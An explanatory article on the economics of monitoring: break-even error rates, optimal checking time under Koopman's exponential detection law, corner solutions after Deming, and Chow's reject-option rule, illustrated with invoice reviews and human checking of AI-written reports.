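# The Optimal Level of Monitoring: Balancing the Cost of Verification Against the Value of Catching Errors

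## Terms and the basic break-even test

The optimal level of monitoring is the amount of checking beyond which further checking costs more than the errors it would catch. The idea comes from economics, statistics and decision theory, and it applies wherever one party has reason to check another's work, as when an office checks a supplier's bills before paying them, a tax authority examines a taxpayer's return, or an analyst reviews an AI system's report before signing it. In most lines of work, a supervisor who insists on catching every error will spend more on finding the last few than those errors could have cost.

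In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) began a theory of law enforcement by observing that a state could identify almost every speeding car if it had enough police officers, but does not hire that many because they would cost too much. This does not settle how much checking is enough.

### The terms

An office that pays suppliers' invoices may have a clerk compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note before paying. The office is the *supervisor*, the party that checks, and the supplier is the *worker*, the party whose work is checked. A worker here can be a person, a firm or an AI system. *Monitoring*, also called checking or verification, is costly effort to find out whether work is correct or whether someone has kept the rules. Its *level* is the amount of that effort, which the office can count in reviews, minutes or dollars.

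The *error rate*, q, is the probability that an invoice contains an error before anyone checks it. The *catch rate*, s, is the probability that a check finds an error that is there. A clerk with a catch rate of 70% finds seven in ten incorrect invoices, but the catch rate doesn't measure how many correct invoices the clerk will query.

An *escaped error* is one that remains after checking, and the *escape cost*, c, is the loss it causes. Catching an error avoids a loss of c minus R, where R is the *repair cost*, because someone still has to correct the invoice. If an overpayment costs $320 to absorb or recover after payment and $20 to correct beforehand, each catch avoids $300. Repair can cost more. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who finds an error in an AI system's output redoes the whole task by hand.

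### The test, and why the second review fails it

One more check pays when

q × s × (c − R) > the cost of the check.

The left side is the *marginal benefit*, the expected loss that a single check avoids, and the right side is that check's *marginal cost*. The total cost is what the office spends on all its checking.

Suppose a review costs $4, 3% of invoices are wrong, a review catches 70% of errors, and each caught error saves $300. A review then saves 0.03 × 0.70 × $300 = $6.30 per invoice on average, so the office gains $2.30 after the cost of the review.

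Suppose a second clerk also reviews every invoice, and the two reviews are independent, so the second clerk has the same 70% chance of catching an error that the first missed. The first clerk leaves 30% of the errors in place, so the error rate at the second review is 0.9%. The second review is worth 0.009 × 0.70 × $300 = $1.89 per invoice, which is less than its $4 cost.

Assessing the two reviews together hides the loss on the second, because the pair returns $8.19 for $8, a small profit. An office keeps $2.30 per invoice if it stops after one review, but only 19 cents if it pays for both. The totals for 10,000 invoices are as follows.

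| Review | Wrong invoices before it | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Cost | Gain from this review | Gain from all reviews so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 210 | $63,000 | $40,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| Second | 90 | 63 | $18,900 | $40,000 | −$21,100 | $1,900 |
| Third | 27 | about 19 | $5,670 | $40,000 | −$34,330 | −$32,430 |

Averages mislead in the same way as totals. Two reviews catch 273 errors for $80,000, an average of $293 each, just under the $300 that a catch is worth. But the errors that only the second review catches cost $635 each to catch.

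A medical example shows how far average cost can differ from marginal cost. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, works through a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki on a cheap test for colon cancer, which the American Cancer Society then recommended doing six times. Of 10,000 people, 72 have the disease, and each test detects eleven cases in twelve. The first test finds 66 of the cancers and the second finds 5.5 more. All six together cost $2,441 per cancer found, but the sixth alone adds about 0.0003 of a cancer for $12,494, or some $47 million per cancer. That figure assumes that repeated tests are independent, and Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed the figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, subtitled "$47 Million that never was". Whatever the exact figure, when each further test finds fewer cases than the one before at a similar price, the average cost per case found understates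 the cost per case found by the last test.

Public agencies have often reported their work in totals. Stigler cites the Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants to enforce the labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. Those figures don't show whether the commission should have inspected more plants or fewer. Stigler's rule was to set the scale of enforcement where marginal return equals marginal cost. He thought the rule would also improve the choice of cases, since an agency judged by its totals has reason to pursue many easy cases and leave the most damaging violators alone.

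### The break-even error rate

The test can also be stated as a threshold, the *break-even error rate* q†, below which checking costs more than it saves. It equals the cost of a check divided by s × (c − R). For the invoice review, it is $4 ÷ (0.70 × $300), or about 1.9%. Invoices arrive with an error rate of 3%, which is above the threshold, but after the first clerk's review the rate is 0.9%, well below it.

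In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) built an experiment around such a threshold. An AI model reviewed short financial briefs that might contain a wrong figure. Its instructions counted each source line it looked up as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. Nine lookups covered the whole brief and, in the trials, caught every error Lijo had planted. A full check thus counted as 27 minutes against a possible loss of 600, so the break-even error rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. At an error rate of 5%, a full check avoids an expected loss of 30 minutes, slightly more than the time it uses, but at 2% it avoids only 12 minutes and isn't worthwhile.

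Government auditors have applied the same reasoning to real bills. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs US federal buildings, wanted to examine only a sample of the utility invoices it had paid, instead of all of them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* (1988), had no objection in principle, provided that the savings exceeded the losses. Its rule compares the cost of examining all the invoices with the cost of examining a sample plus the errors that go undetected in the rest. Since both sides include the cost of the sample, the rule reduces to comparing the cost of examining the other invoices with the errors in them. This is the break-even test with a catch rate of 100% and no repair cost. GAO still rejected the plan as proposed, because GSA intended to leave unaudited any bill below its own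 estimate and so would not have known how many of those bills were wrong.

### Complications in the catch rate and the cost

Assuming that the two clerks miss errors independently overstates the value of the second review, because a forged delivery note that fooled one clerk will probably fool the next. Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors are very costly, draws on earlier research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. A clerk who meets nine bad invoices in a thousand may well catch fewer than 70% of them. A better method, such as a program that matches each invoice against the order, could raise the catch rate. But even a perfect second review would be worth only 0.009 × $300 = $2.70, so no review that costs $4 can pay for itself at this point.

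*Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that each further increase in the catch rate costs more than the last. Its reasoning is that a quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the others requires recomputation, outside sources or an expert.

The cost of a check also includes false alarms. If the clerk queries a correct invoice, someone spends time confirming that it is correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, fixes the share of flags that point to real errors at 80%, so an AI system that detects more errors also sends reviewers more false flags.

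The same simulation separates detecting an error from correcting it. In its main case, the AI system flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. When humans review only what the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions still meet the simulation's target if either figure is cut to 60%. The break-even test assumes that every caught error is corrected. If corrections might fail, the supervisor should multiply the catch rate by the chance that a correction succeeds.

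The test does not cover whether to hand the work over in the first place. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, bases that decision on the cost of checking an output relative to the cost of producing it. Copying fields out of a form is slow to do and quick to check, so a tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything. But the tool is not worth using when checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it.

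### Finding errors and deterring them

So far the invoices have contained only honest mistakes, and the value of a review has come from the errors it finds. But some suppliers pad their bills on purpose, and reviewing their invoices also has value through *deterrence*, the reduction in violations that comes from the prospect of being caught. Stigler, whose theory owed much to Gary Becker's work on crime and punishment, used the expected punishment as a first approximation of the deterrent effect. By this measure, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain fine of $100.

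The difference matters because the test doesn't count errors that reviews deter. Suppose that an office reviews every invoice and that only 1% are wrong. Under the test, each review is worth 0.01 × 0.70 × $300 = $2.10, so the office should stop reviewing and save $1.90 per invoice. That is right if all the errors are honest. But suppose the rate is 1% only because suppliers know that a clerk will look, and would rise to 3% if the reviews stopped. Without reviews, the office would lose 0.03 × $320 = $9.60 per invoice. With them, it pays $4 for the review and $1.10 for repairs and escaped errors, or $5.10 in all, so reviewing saves $4.50 per invoice.

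Stigler's figures for counterfeiting raise the same difficulty. In fiscal 1967 the Secret Service reported that the public lost $1,658,100.75 to counterfeit money, and Stigler guessed that the agency spent about half of its $17 million budget suppressing it. By that estimate, enforcement cost about five times as much as the public lost, but the loss occurred with the Secret Service at work, and the totals do not show how large it would have been otherwise. Stigler thought the useful question was whether one more dollar of enforcement, less the fines it brought in, would reduce the counterfeit money passed by a dollar.

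### Where the model came from and what it assumes

Several fields developed this reasoning largely independently. Quality control engineers worked out how often to repeat the inspection of a critical component by weighing the cost of inspection against the costs of passing a bad part and rejecting a good one. Search theory, to which Bernard Koopman contributed in the 1940s and 1950s, dealt with how to divide effort among the places where a target might be. Lijo derives the best length of time to spend checking a draft as a special case of Koopman's result. Becker and Stigler applied the comparison to law enforcement around 1970. From the 1970s on, economists of the firm counted what owners spend on watching managers, and the losses that remain despite this, among the costs of having someone else run the business.

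The basic model rests on four assumptions, any of which could fail in the invoice office. The first is that the office knows its inputs. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which paid about 78,000 contract vouchers a month, thought it knew its inputs when it asked to use sampling for many vouchers that the rules required it to examine in full. Its staff had found errors in 13.4% of 15,021 vouchers. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) rejected that rate as a basis for projecting losses because the request did not show how the staff had picked the vouchers, and they had counted only the first error on each. If examiners pick invoices that look suspicious, they will find a higher error rate than the pile as a whole has.

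The model also assumes that workers do not react to being checked, so 3% of invoices are wrong whether or not anyone looks. Checking can lower that rate by deterring errors, which helps the supervisor, but it can also raise the rate if a supplier takes less care because a clerk will find the mistakes.

The model assumes unlimited reviewer time, so the office can buy as many $4 reviews as pass the test. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service had the equivalent of only six and a half full-time examiners, and GAO suspected that the proposed sample was based more on the number of examiners than on any view of acceptable risk. When reviewer time is limited, a review that passes the test may still be a mistake, because the reviewer could have caught more by spending that time elsewhere.

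Finally, the test assumes that the supervisor bears the whole loss when an error escapes. Lijo remarks that the cost often falls on someone else, and an office that can pass its overpayments on to a client has little reason to spend $4 on preventing them. Under American law, by contrast, a federal certifying officer who approves an improper payment must normally repay it personally, while the government pays for the checking. Such an officer may want many reviews that fail the break-even test.

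## Deriving the optimal amount of checking for one task

Each review at the invoice office cost $4 and had a 70% chance of catching an error. Many other checks can be as short or as long as the checker chooses. An analyst who must sign an AI system's report can read it for two minutes or for an hour, and has to decide when to stop.

It helps to count every cost in minutes. The check lasts v minutes, and s(v) is the probability that a check of that length finds an error if the report contains one. With error rate q, repair cost R and escape cost c, the expected cost of one report is

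v + q·s(v)·R + q·(1 − s(v))·c.

The terms are the time spent checking, the expected cost of repairing an error the check finds, and the expected loss from an error it misses. The formula assumes that each report has at most one error that matters and that every repair succeeds.

### The first-order condition

Collecting the terms in s(v) turns the cost into

v + q·c − q·(c − R)·s(v).

An analyst who signs without reading faces an expected cost of q·c. Checking adds v minutes and removes q·(c − R)·s(v). The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to v is zero:

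1 − q·s′(v)·(c − R) = 0, or

q·s′(v)·(c − R) = 1.

Here s′(v) is how fast the catch rate is still rising after v minutes, or roughly the chance that the next minute finds an error if there is one. Multiplying it by the chance of an error and by the loss that a catch avoids gives the marginal benefit of another minute. The marginal cost, on the right, is one minute. This is the same break-even test, applied to the next minute of a review instead of the whole review.

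Economists call such an equation a first-order condition. It holds wherever the cost curve is flat, which can be at a maximum or a minimum. Diminishing returns guarantee a minimum. If each minute adds less to the catch rate than the minute before, the marginal benefit falls throughout the check. A further minute avoids more than a minute of expected loss until the marginal benefit reaches one, and less after that. The second derivative of the cost, −q·(c − R)·s″(v), is positive because s″ is negative and c is larger than R. If the marginal benefit is below one from the start, the best v is zero.

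Returns to checking don't always diminish from the start. An analyst who needs ten minutes to open the source files finds no errors in that time, then starts finding them quickly. The first-order condition can then hold at two points, and the earlier one is the worst time to stop, because the analyst has done the preparation but hardly used it.

Iida (1984) derived the same rule for search problems in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*. A searcher pays for effort and earns a reward for finding a target hidden in one of several boxes, and should stop when the expected marginal reward falls below the cost. Iida used a particular formula for the chance of detection but noted that the results hold for any formula that is smooth, strictly increasing and subject to diminishing returns.

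### The exponential detection law

Turning the condition into a number of minutes requires a formula for s(v). The usual choice is the exponential detection law,

s(v) = 1 − exp(−v/κ),

where κ is the mean search time, the average time needed to find an error that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, a check finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

The law comes from the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. In *The Theory of Search*, Koopman (1957) published material similar to a chapter of his confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. Richardson (1986) reports in *Search Theory* that planners later used the theory to search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966.

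Koopman's original searcher was a ship or aircraft that moved at random over an area A and saw everything within a strip of width W. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, sets out the reasoning. If a path of length L is cut into n short pieces, each piece sweeps an area of W·L/n and has a chance of W·L/(n·A) of passing over the target. If the pieces lie independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − W·L/(n·A))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−W·L/A) as n grows.

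An aircraft that sweeps a strip 2 miles wide for 500 miles could search all of a 1,000-square-mile area once. But a random path crosses itself, so the aircraft has only a 63% chance of finding the target. Returns diminish because a growing share of the effort goes over ground already searched.

For a document, each short piece of checking is a glance. Suppose the analyst glances at a different spot every six seconds, with no idea where the error might be, and each glance has a 2% chance of landing on it. Fifty glances take five minutes, and the chance that they all miss is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%. The exponential law with κ = 5 gives 36.8%.

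Shubert objected that the derivation is not strictly consistent. Taking n to infinity requires the searcher's positions at any two moments to be independent, however close together the moments are, and a ship cannot move that way. When he modelled the path as a continuous random motion instead, the chance of detection at first grew with the square root of time, rather than in proportion to time as under the exponential law. The objection has less force for a reader, who can jump from page one to page nine.

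*The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* modelled industrial inspection as random search to find the working speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. A follow-up, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, did the same for systematic search. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect circuit boards for faults and found that they searched systematically rather than at random.

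### Solving for the checking time

Under the exponential law, the catch rate rises at the speed

s′(v) = (1/κ)·exp(−v/κ).

At the start of the check, this is 1/κ. The first moment of checking therefore pays only if q·(c − R)/κ is more than one, which means that q must exceed

q† = κ/(c − R).

This is the break-even error rate for a check of adjustable length. Above it, putting s′(v) into the first-order condition gives

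q·(c − R)/κ · exp(−v/κ) = 1.

The fraction (c − R)/κ is 1/q†, so

(q/q†)·exp(−v/κ) = 1.

Multiplying both sides by exp(v/κ) gives

exp(v/κ) = q/q†,

and taking logarithms gives the optimal checking time,

v* = κ·ln(q/q†).

At or below q†, the optimal time is zero.

Lijo works through an example with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to undo if it is not caught. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of reports contain an error, q/q† is 11.8 and the analyst should check for 5 × ln(11.8) = 12.3 minutes. The costs of shorter and longer checks at that error rate are as follows, in minutes.

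| Checking time | Catch rate | Expected repair | Expected loss from escapes | Total expected cost | Saving per further minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.6 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.9 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 1.6 |
| 12.3 | 92% | 0.9 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 95% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 22.1 | 0.2 |

The best check cuts the expected loss, including checking time, from 60 minutes to about 18. Most of that reduction comes early in the check, and the total hardly changes between ten and fifteen minutes of checking. Continuing to twenty minutes would take 7.7 more minutes and avoid only about four minutes of loss, so it is better to stop even with 8% of the errors still unfound.

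### Why a better worker does not improve the final work

Repeating the calculation for other error rates produces a pattern that few supervisors would expect.

| Error rate before checking | Optimal checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Reports with an escaped error | Expected cost (minutes) | Cost if unchecked (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
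| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 | 180.0 |

With optimal checking, 0.85% of reports go out with an error, whether the worker makes errors in 1% of reports or in 30%. The escape rate is q·(1 − s(v*)) = q·exp(−v*/κ). At the optimum, exp(−v*/κ) = q†/q, so q cancels and the escape rate equals q†.

The analyst stops when another minute would find an error in only one report in 590, because at that point a minute of checking costs as much as it saves on average. Under the exponential law, checking finds the remaining errors at a rate of one-fifth per minute, so errors must remain in five of every 590 reports, or 0.85%, when the analyst stops. The number of errors at the start affects only how long the analyst takes to reach that level.

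Replacing a worker who errs in 30% of reports with one who errs in 10% saves 7.5 minutes per report, 5.5 from checking and 2 from repairs. None of the saving comes from fewer escaped errors. Lijo concludes that a better AI model makes the work faster but does not reduce errors in the final product until the model is good enough to use unchecked. Further improvements reduce those errors only when the worker's error rate is below q†.

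The checking time saved also depends on the ratio between the old and new error rates. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves κ·ln 10, or about 2.3κ, minutes of checking (11.5 minutes in the example), as long as the rate stays above q†. If q† is below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves exactly as much checking as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, although the first gain is ten times as large in percentage points.

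These results depend on the supervisor shortening the check as the worker improves. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1% but the analyst keeps reading for 12.3 minutes. Escapes also fall tenfold, to 0.085%, but the total per report is 12.9 minutes instead of 5.9, so the higher quality is not worth the extra time under these assumptions.

Lijo's paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, written with substantial help from an AI model. This matters less than usual for the result itself, because readers can check the algebra. Lijo claims only a new application of Koopman's result, not new mathematics. Koopman's searcher had a fixed amount of effort to divide among many places. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, gives the optimal effort at each place as log(p/λ), where p is the chance that the target is there and λ is a number set so that the effort adds up to the total.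 Places where p is below λ get no effort. After the search, every searched place has the same chance, λ, of holding a target that the searcher missed. Checking a single report is the case of one place, with q† as λ.

The algebra can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Lijo lists the prediction among those still untested.

### Other detection curves

The constant escape rate depends heavily on the exponential law. Define the *find rate* as s′(v)/(1 − s(v)), the speed at which the check is finding the errors that it has not yet found. The first-order condition then gives, for any curve with an optimum above zero,

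escaped errors = 1 ÷ ((c − R) × the find rate when checking stops).

The exponential law is the only curve with a constant find rate. That rate is 1/κ, so the escape rate is always κ/(c − R).

In practice the find rate may well fall during a check, because the checker finds the easy errors first. Richardson mentions work on searches in which the strength of the sensor is uncertain, and the same mathematics applies when some errors are harder to spot than others. If the find rate varies from error to error according to an exponential distribution with a mean of one-fifth per minute, the catch rate becomes 1 − 1/(1 + v/5). *Delegation and Verification Under AI* offers a curve of this form as an alternative to the exponential law. Under this curve, a poor worker's report still gets a longer check, but the errors left near the end are hard to find, so more of them escape. The escape rate rises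 with the square root of q, so a worker whose q is ten times lower cuts it by about two-thirds.

The find rate can also rise, for example when a reader works through a report without going back, because less and less is left to search. Drury and Chi's students may have been closer to this case. In the extreme case, a reader covers the whole report once in five minutes and recognises every error on sight, and so misses none. The full check in Lijo's experiment worked this way.

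Lijo tried two curves from the Weibull family, one in which the find rate falls and one in which it rises. In both cases the logarithmic formula failed and the escape rate changed with q. The table below compares the share of reports that go out with an error under several assumptions, always with c − R = 590 minutes and the optimal amount of checking.

| Assumption about checking | Error rate 2% | Error rate 10% | Error rate 30% |
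|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential law, κ = 5, reading on after a find | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Exponential law, κ = 5, stopping at the first error | 0.84% | 0.77% | 0.60% |
| Falling find rate, s = 1 − 1/(1 + v/5) | 1.3% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Rising find rate, s = 1 − exp(−(v/5)²) | 0.31% | 0.22% | 0.19% |

In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) judged the exponential law fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" in others. For reports whose errors range from typing slips to bad reasoning, a falling find rate seems more likely. If so, a better worker does improve the final work, but by less than the fall in its own error rate.

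### Stopping early, and reports with several errors

The derivation also assumes that the analyst chooses v in advance and keeps reading after finding an error. This fits poorly with the assumption that a report has at most one error that matters, because an analyst who believed that would fix the error and stop.

If the analyst stops after finding an error, Iida's rule applies directly. Each minute of reading without finding an error lowers the probability that the report contains one, and the analyst should give up when that probability falls to q†. At an error rate of 10%, the analyst reads for at most 12.8 minutes. The expected cost falls from 18.3 minutes to 17.5 because the analyst no longer keeps reading after finding an error.

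When such a check finds no error in a report, the report still has a 0.85% chance of containing one, whoever wrote it. But a worse worker produces fewer reports that pass the check, and the analyst corrects the rest. The share of all reports with an undetected error therefore falls slightly as the worker gets worse, to 0.60% at an error rate of 30%.

Many reports contain several errors. The formulas still hold, with the expected number of errors in place of q, if the analyst finds each error independently, reads for a time fixed in advance, and loses the same amount for every error missed. They fail when errors come in clusters, because finding one is then a reason to keep looking. They also fail when the total loss isn't proportional to the number of errors missed. If a single wrong figure is enough to discredit a report, correcting four errors out of five avoids very little of the loss,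 and finding the fifth justifies far more checking time than the first-order condition gives.

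## When checking everything or nothing is optimal

The first-order condition finds the best amount of checking only when that amount lies between none and all, which economists call an interior optimum. An optimum at either extreme is a *corner solution*. When checking everything is optimal, the last unit of checking may be worth far more than it costs, but nothing is left to check. When checking nothing is optimal, the first unit isn't worth its cost. A supervisor who looks only for the point where marginal benefit equals marginal cost may find none, or may find one that is worse than not checking at all.

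### Constant returns

Returns diminish within a single report because a growing share of the reading covers material already checked, but they may not diminish across many separate items. Suppose the invoice office receives a batch of 1,000 invoices, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong. A $4 review avoids an expected loss of $6.30 on the first invoice and the same on the thousandth. Each review therefore gains $2.30, and the office should review the whole batch. At an error rate of 1%, each review would lose $1.90, and the office should do none. Marginal benefit equals marginal cost only at the break-even rate of 1.9%, where the number of reviews makes no difference.

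W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality in Japanese industry, gave this rule for incoming parts in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) restates it using the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and no parts if it is below. The ratio is the break-even error rate when inspection catches every defect and there is no separate repair cost. Lijo's financial briefs had much the same structure, since the nine lookups were each worth about the same, and the AI reviewers there tended to check everything or nothing.

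Many firms inspect only a sample and let the result decide whether to accept the rest of the batch. Deming thought this practice, called acceptance sampling, was a waste of money. Suppose the clerk reviews 100 of the 1,000 invoices and finds eight errors, far more than usual. If each invoice is wrong independently with a probability of 3%, the other 900 still contain 27 errors on average, just as a run of heads doesn't change the odds of the next coin toss. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in *On the Dependence of Sampling Inspection Plans Upon Population Distributions* (1943) that when defects arise independently at a constant rate, the number in the sample is independent of the number in the remainder.

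Sampling becomes informative when the error rate varies from batch to batch. Call a batch's error rate p. A sample of n invoices then contains n·p errors on average and the remaining m contain m·p, so across batches the covariance between the two counts is

n × m × the variance of p.

With a constant p the variance is zero, and the sample carries no news about the rest. If p varies, a bad sample points to a bad remainder. (The relation can also run the other way. If a batch contains exactly 30 errors, each one in the sample means one fewer elsewhere.)

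The table gives the office's expected gain per batch from three policies. Under the sampling policy, the clerk reviews 100 invoices and goes on to the other 900 only after finding at least two errors.

| Error rate of the batches | Review none | Sample first | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3% | $0 | $1,520 | $2,300 |
| Always 1% | $0 | −$460 | −$1,900 |
| 1% in half of them, 5% in the others | $0 | $2,640 | $2,300 |

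With a constant error rate, sampling always does worse than one of the extremes, because whether the clerk reviews the other 900 depends only on chance. In the last row the error rate still averages 3% but varies between batches, so a sample helps the clerk tell which batches are worth reviewing.

Deming's rule therefore depends on a stable process. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) described stability, or "statistical control", as a state of randomness, in which variation in the results shows no sign of a special cause such as a badly set machine. He regarded stability as something a factory has to achieve, by finding the special causes and removing them one by one. Without it, he thought, a manufacturer can't rationally predict what tomorrow's product will be like.

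So even a supervisor who rightly inspects nothing needs a way to notice change. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes studies that count what is in an existing stock from studies that guide action on the process that produces it. Samples of invoices taken over several months may show that the supplier's error rate has risen, even though a sample of today's invoices can't improve the decision about the rest of a stable batch.

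Baudin considers a car-parts supplier that delivers 1,000 units a day and has sent three defective ones in the last million. An uninspected delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no defect. Inspecting 260 units raises that to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9%. Returns are constant because the risk falls in proportion to the number of units inspected. If an inspection cost $1, inspecting every unit would pay only if a defective one cost more than about $333,000. But Baudin would treat a single defect as strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and would then inspect everything until the process recovered.

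The escape cost in the rule is hard to estimate. Deming denied that anyone could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the business lost because of it, and Baudin thinks that damage to a firm's reputation is the largest part of the cost. But the office only needs to know whether its invoices' error rate is above or below the break-even rate, and that may be obvious if the error rate is three in a million or one in five.

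### Items with different risks

Invoices in a batch rarely all carry the same risk, and the office may know something about each one before reviewing it. Let pᵢ be the probability that invoice i is wrong, given what the office knows. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the invoices, and the decision about one invoice doesn't affect the cost of another. The office can therefore minimise the total by applying the break-even test to each invoice separately and reviewing exactly those for which pᵢ is above q†, or 1.9%.

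C. K. Chow derived the rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine can accept its best guess or reject the item, which leaves the decision to someone else. Rejecting an item has a cost, but a smaller one than a wrong guess, so the machine should reject exactly the items whose probability of error is above a threshold set by the two costs. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with this cost-based model, now usually called classification with a reject option.

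Suppose the batch of 1,000 invoices consists of the following groups.

| Group | Invoices | Error rate | Gain from reviewing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat orders | 700 | 0.5% | −$2,065 |
| Changed orders | 250 | 5% | $1,625 |
| New suppliers | 50 | 28% | $2,740 |

The average error rate is again 3%. An office that knew only this average would review everything and gain $2,300. If it also knew which invoices were riskier, it would review only the changed orders and the new suppliers and gain $4,365. It would then review 30% of the batch, even though the decision for each invoice is all or nothing.

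If the risks form a continuous range instead of a few groups, the marginal condition applies again. Lowering the threshold slightly adds invoices whose error probability is close to the threshold, so if moving it from 2% to 1.9% adds 100 invoices, they contain about two errors. The office should stop lowering the threshold when reviewing the next invoice avoids only $4 of expected loss. Chow used the same relation to calculate the error rate of the accepted items from the share of items rejected at each threshold, without checking the accepted items.

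That calculation and the rule both assume that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. For example, an office that estimates the risk of new suppliers at half its true value should review their invoices when the estimate is above 0.95%, not 1.9%. Errors far from the threshold don't change the decision, because the office reviews an invoice whether it estimates the risk at 20% or 28%.

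### Evidence too weak to change a decision

So far we have assumed that a check either finds an error or misses it. But many checks produce only hints, such as a passage that reads oddly or a low score from a program. A hint is valuable only if it changes what the supervisor does.

Suppose a supervisor can release a draft, or discard it and have someone redo it. Redoing a draft takes 60 minutes, releasing a wrong one loses 600 minutes, and 3% of drafts are wrong. Releasing every draft unread loses an average of 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes per draft. This is much less than 60, so without further evidence the supervisor releases them.

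After a warning, discarding is better only if the draft now has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, since 0.10 × 600 = 60. The odds that a draft is wrong start at 3 to 97, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio L, the number of times likelier the warning is on a wrong draft than on a sound one. The warning changes the decision only if

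L × 3/97 > 1/9, or L > 97/27 ≈ 3.6.

A skim that raises a warning on 30% of wrong drafts and 10% of sound ones has a ratio of 3. A draft with a warning then has an 8.5% chance of being wrong. Releasing it loses 51 minutes on average, which is still less than 60, so the supervisor releases it. The warning is evidence of an error, but the skim has no value here because the supervisor releases the draft with or without a warning.

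More careful reading can bring the ratio above 3.6. If the supervisor discards every draft that gets a warning, and a check warns on a share a of wrong drafts and b of sound ones, its value per draft is

0.03 × a × (600 − 60) − 0.97 × b × 60 = 16.2a − 58.2b,

or zero if that is negative, because the supervisor can ignore the warnings. Imagine a reader whose warnings begin as guesses, falling on 20% of all drafts, and improve steadily until they are perfect after ten minutes.

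| Minutes of reading | Warnings on wrong drafts | Warnings on sound drafts | Chance that a draft with a warning is wrong | Value of the warnings (minutes) | Value less reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 16% | 6.5% | 0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 52% | 12% | 11.8% | 1.4 | −2.6 |
| 6 | 68% | 8% | 20.8% | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 84% | 4% | 39.4% | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 16.2 | 6.2 |

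The first 3.4 minutes of reading are worth nothing, and each minute after that is worth about 2.5 minutes. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes this shape, where value rises in straight segments that meet at kinks where the evidence changes the chosen action. A supervisor who tested only the first minute would decide not to read and miss the 6.2 minutes saved by reading to the end.

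In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the problem can also arise when the choice isn't between just a few options. According to the theorem, as restated by Chade and Schlee (2001) in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero if the evidence improves smoothly from nothing and the best decision shifts smoothly as beliefs change. For example, a firm that sets aside a reserve against errors would adjust it only slightly in response to slight evidence, and near the best reserve a small adjustment hardly affects the expected cost. An adjustment a tenth as large saves about a hundredth as much. If information has no marginal value at first but becomes valuable later, it must have increasing returns somewhere in between.

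Chade and Schlee conclude that people who pay for information won't buy small amounts, and that the quantity they want jumps as the price changes. In the example, the supervisor should read for the full ten minutes if a minute of reading costs less than 1.62 minutes of the loss, and not at all if it costs more. Five minutes is never the best choice at any price. Measuring information in other units doesn't remove the difficulty when even a small amount has a cost.

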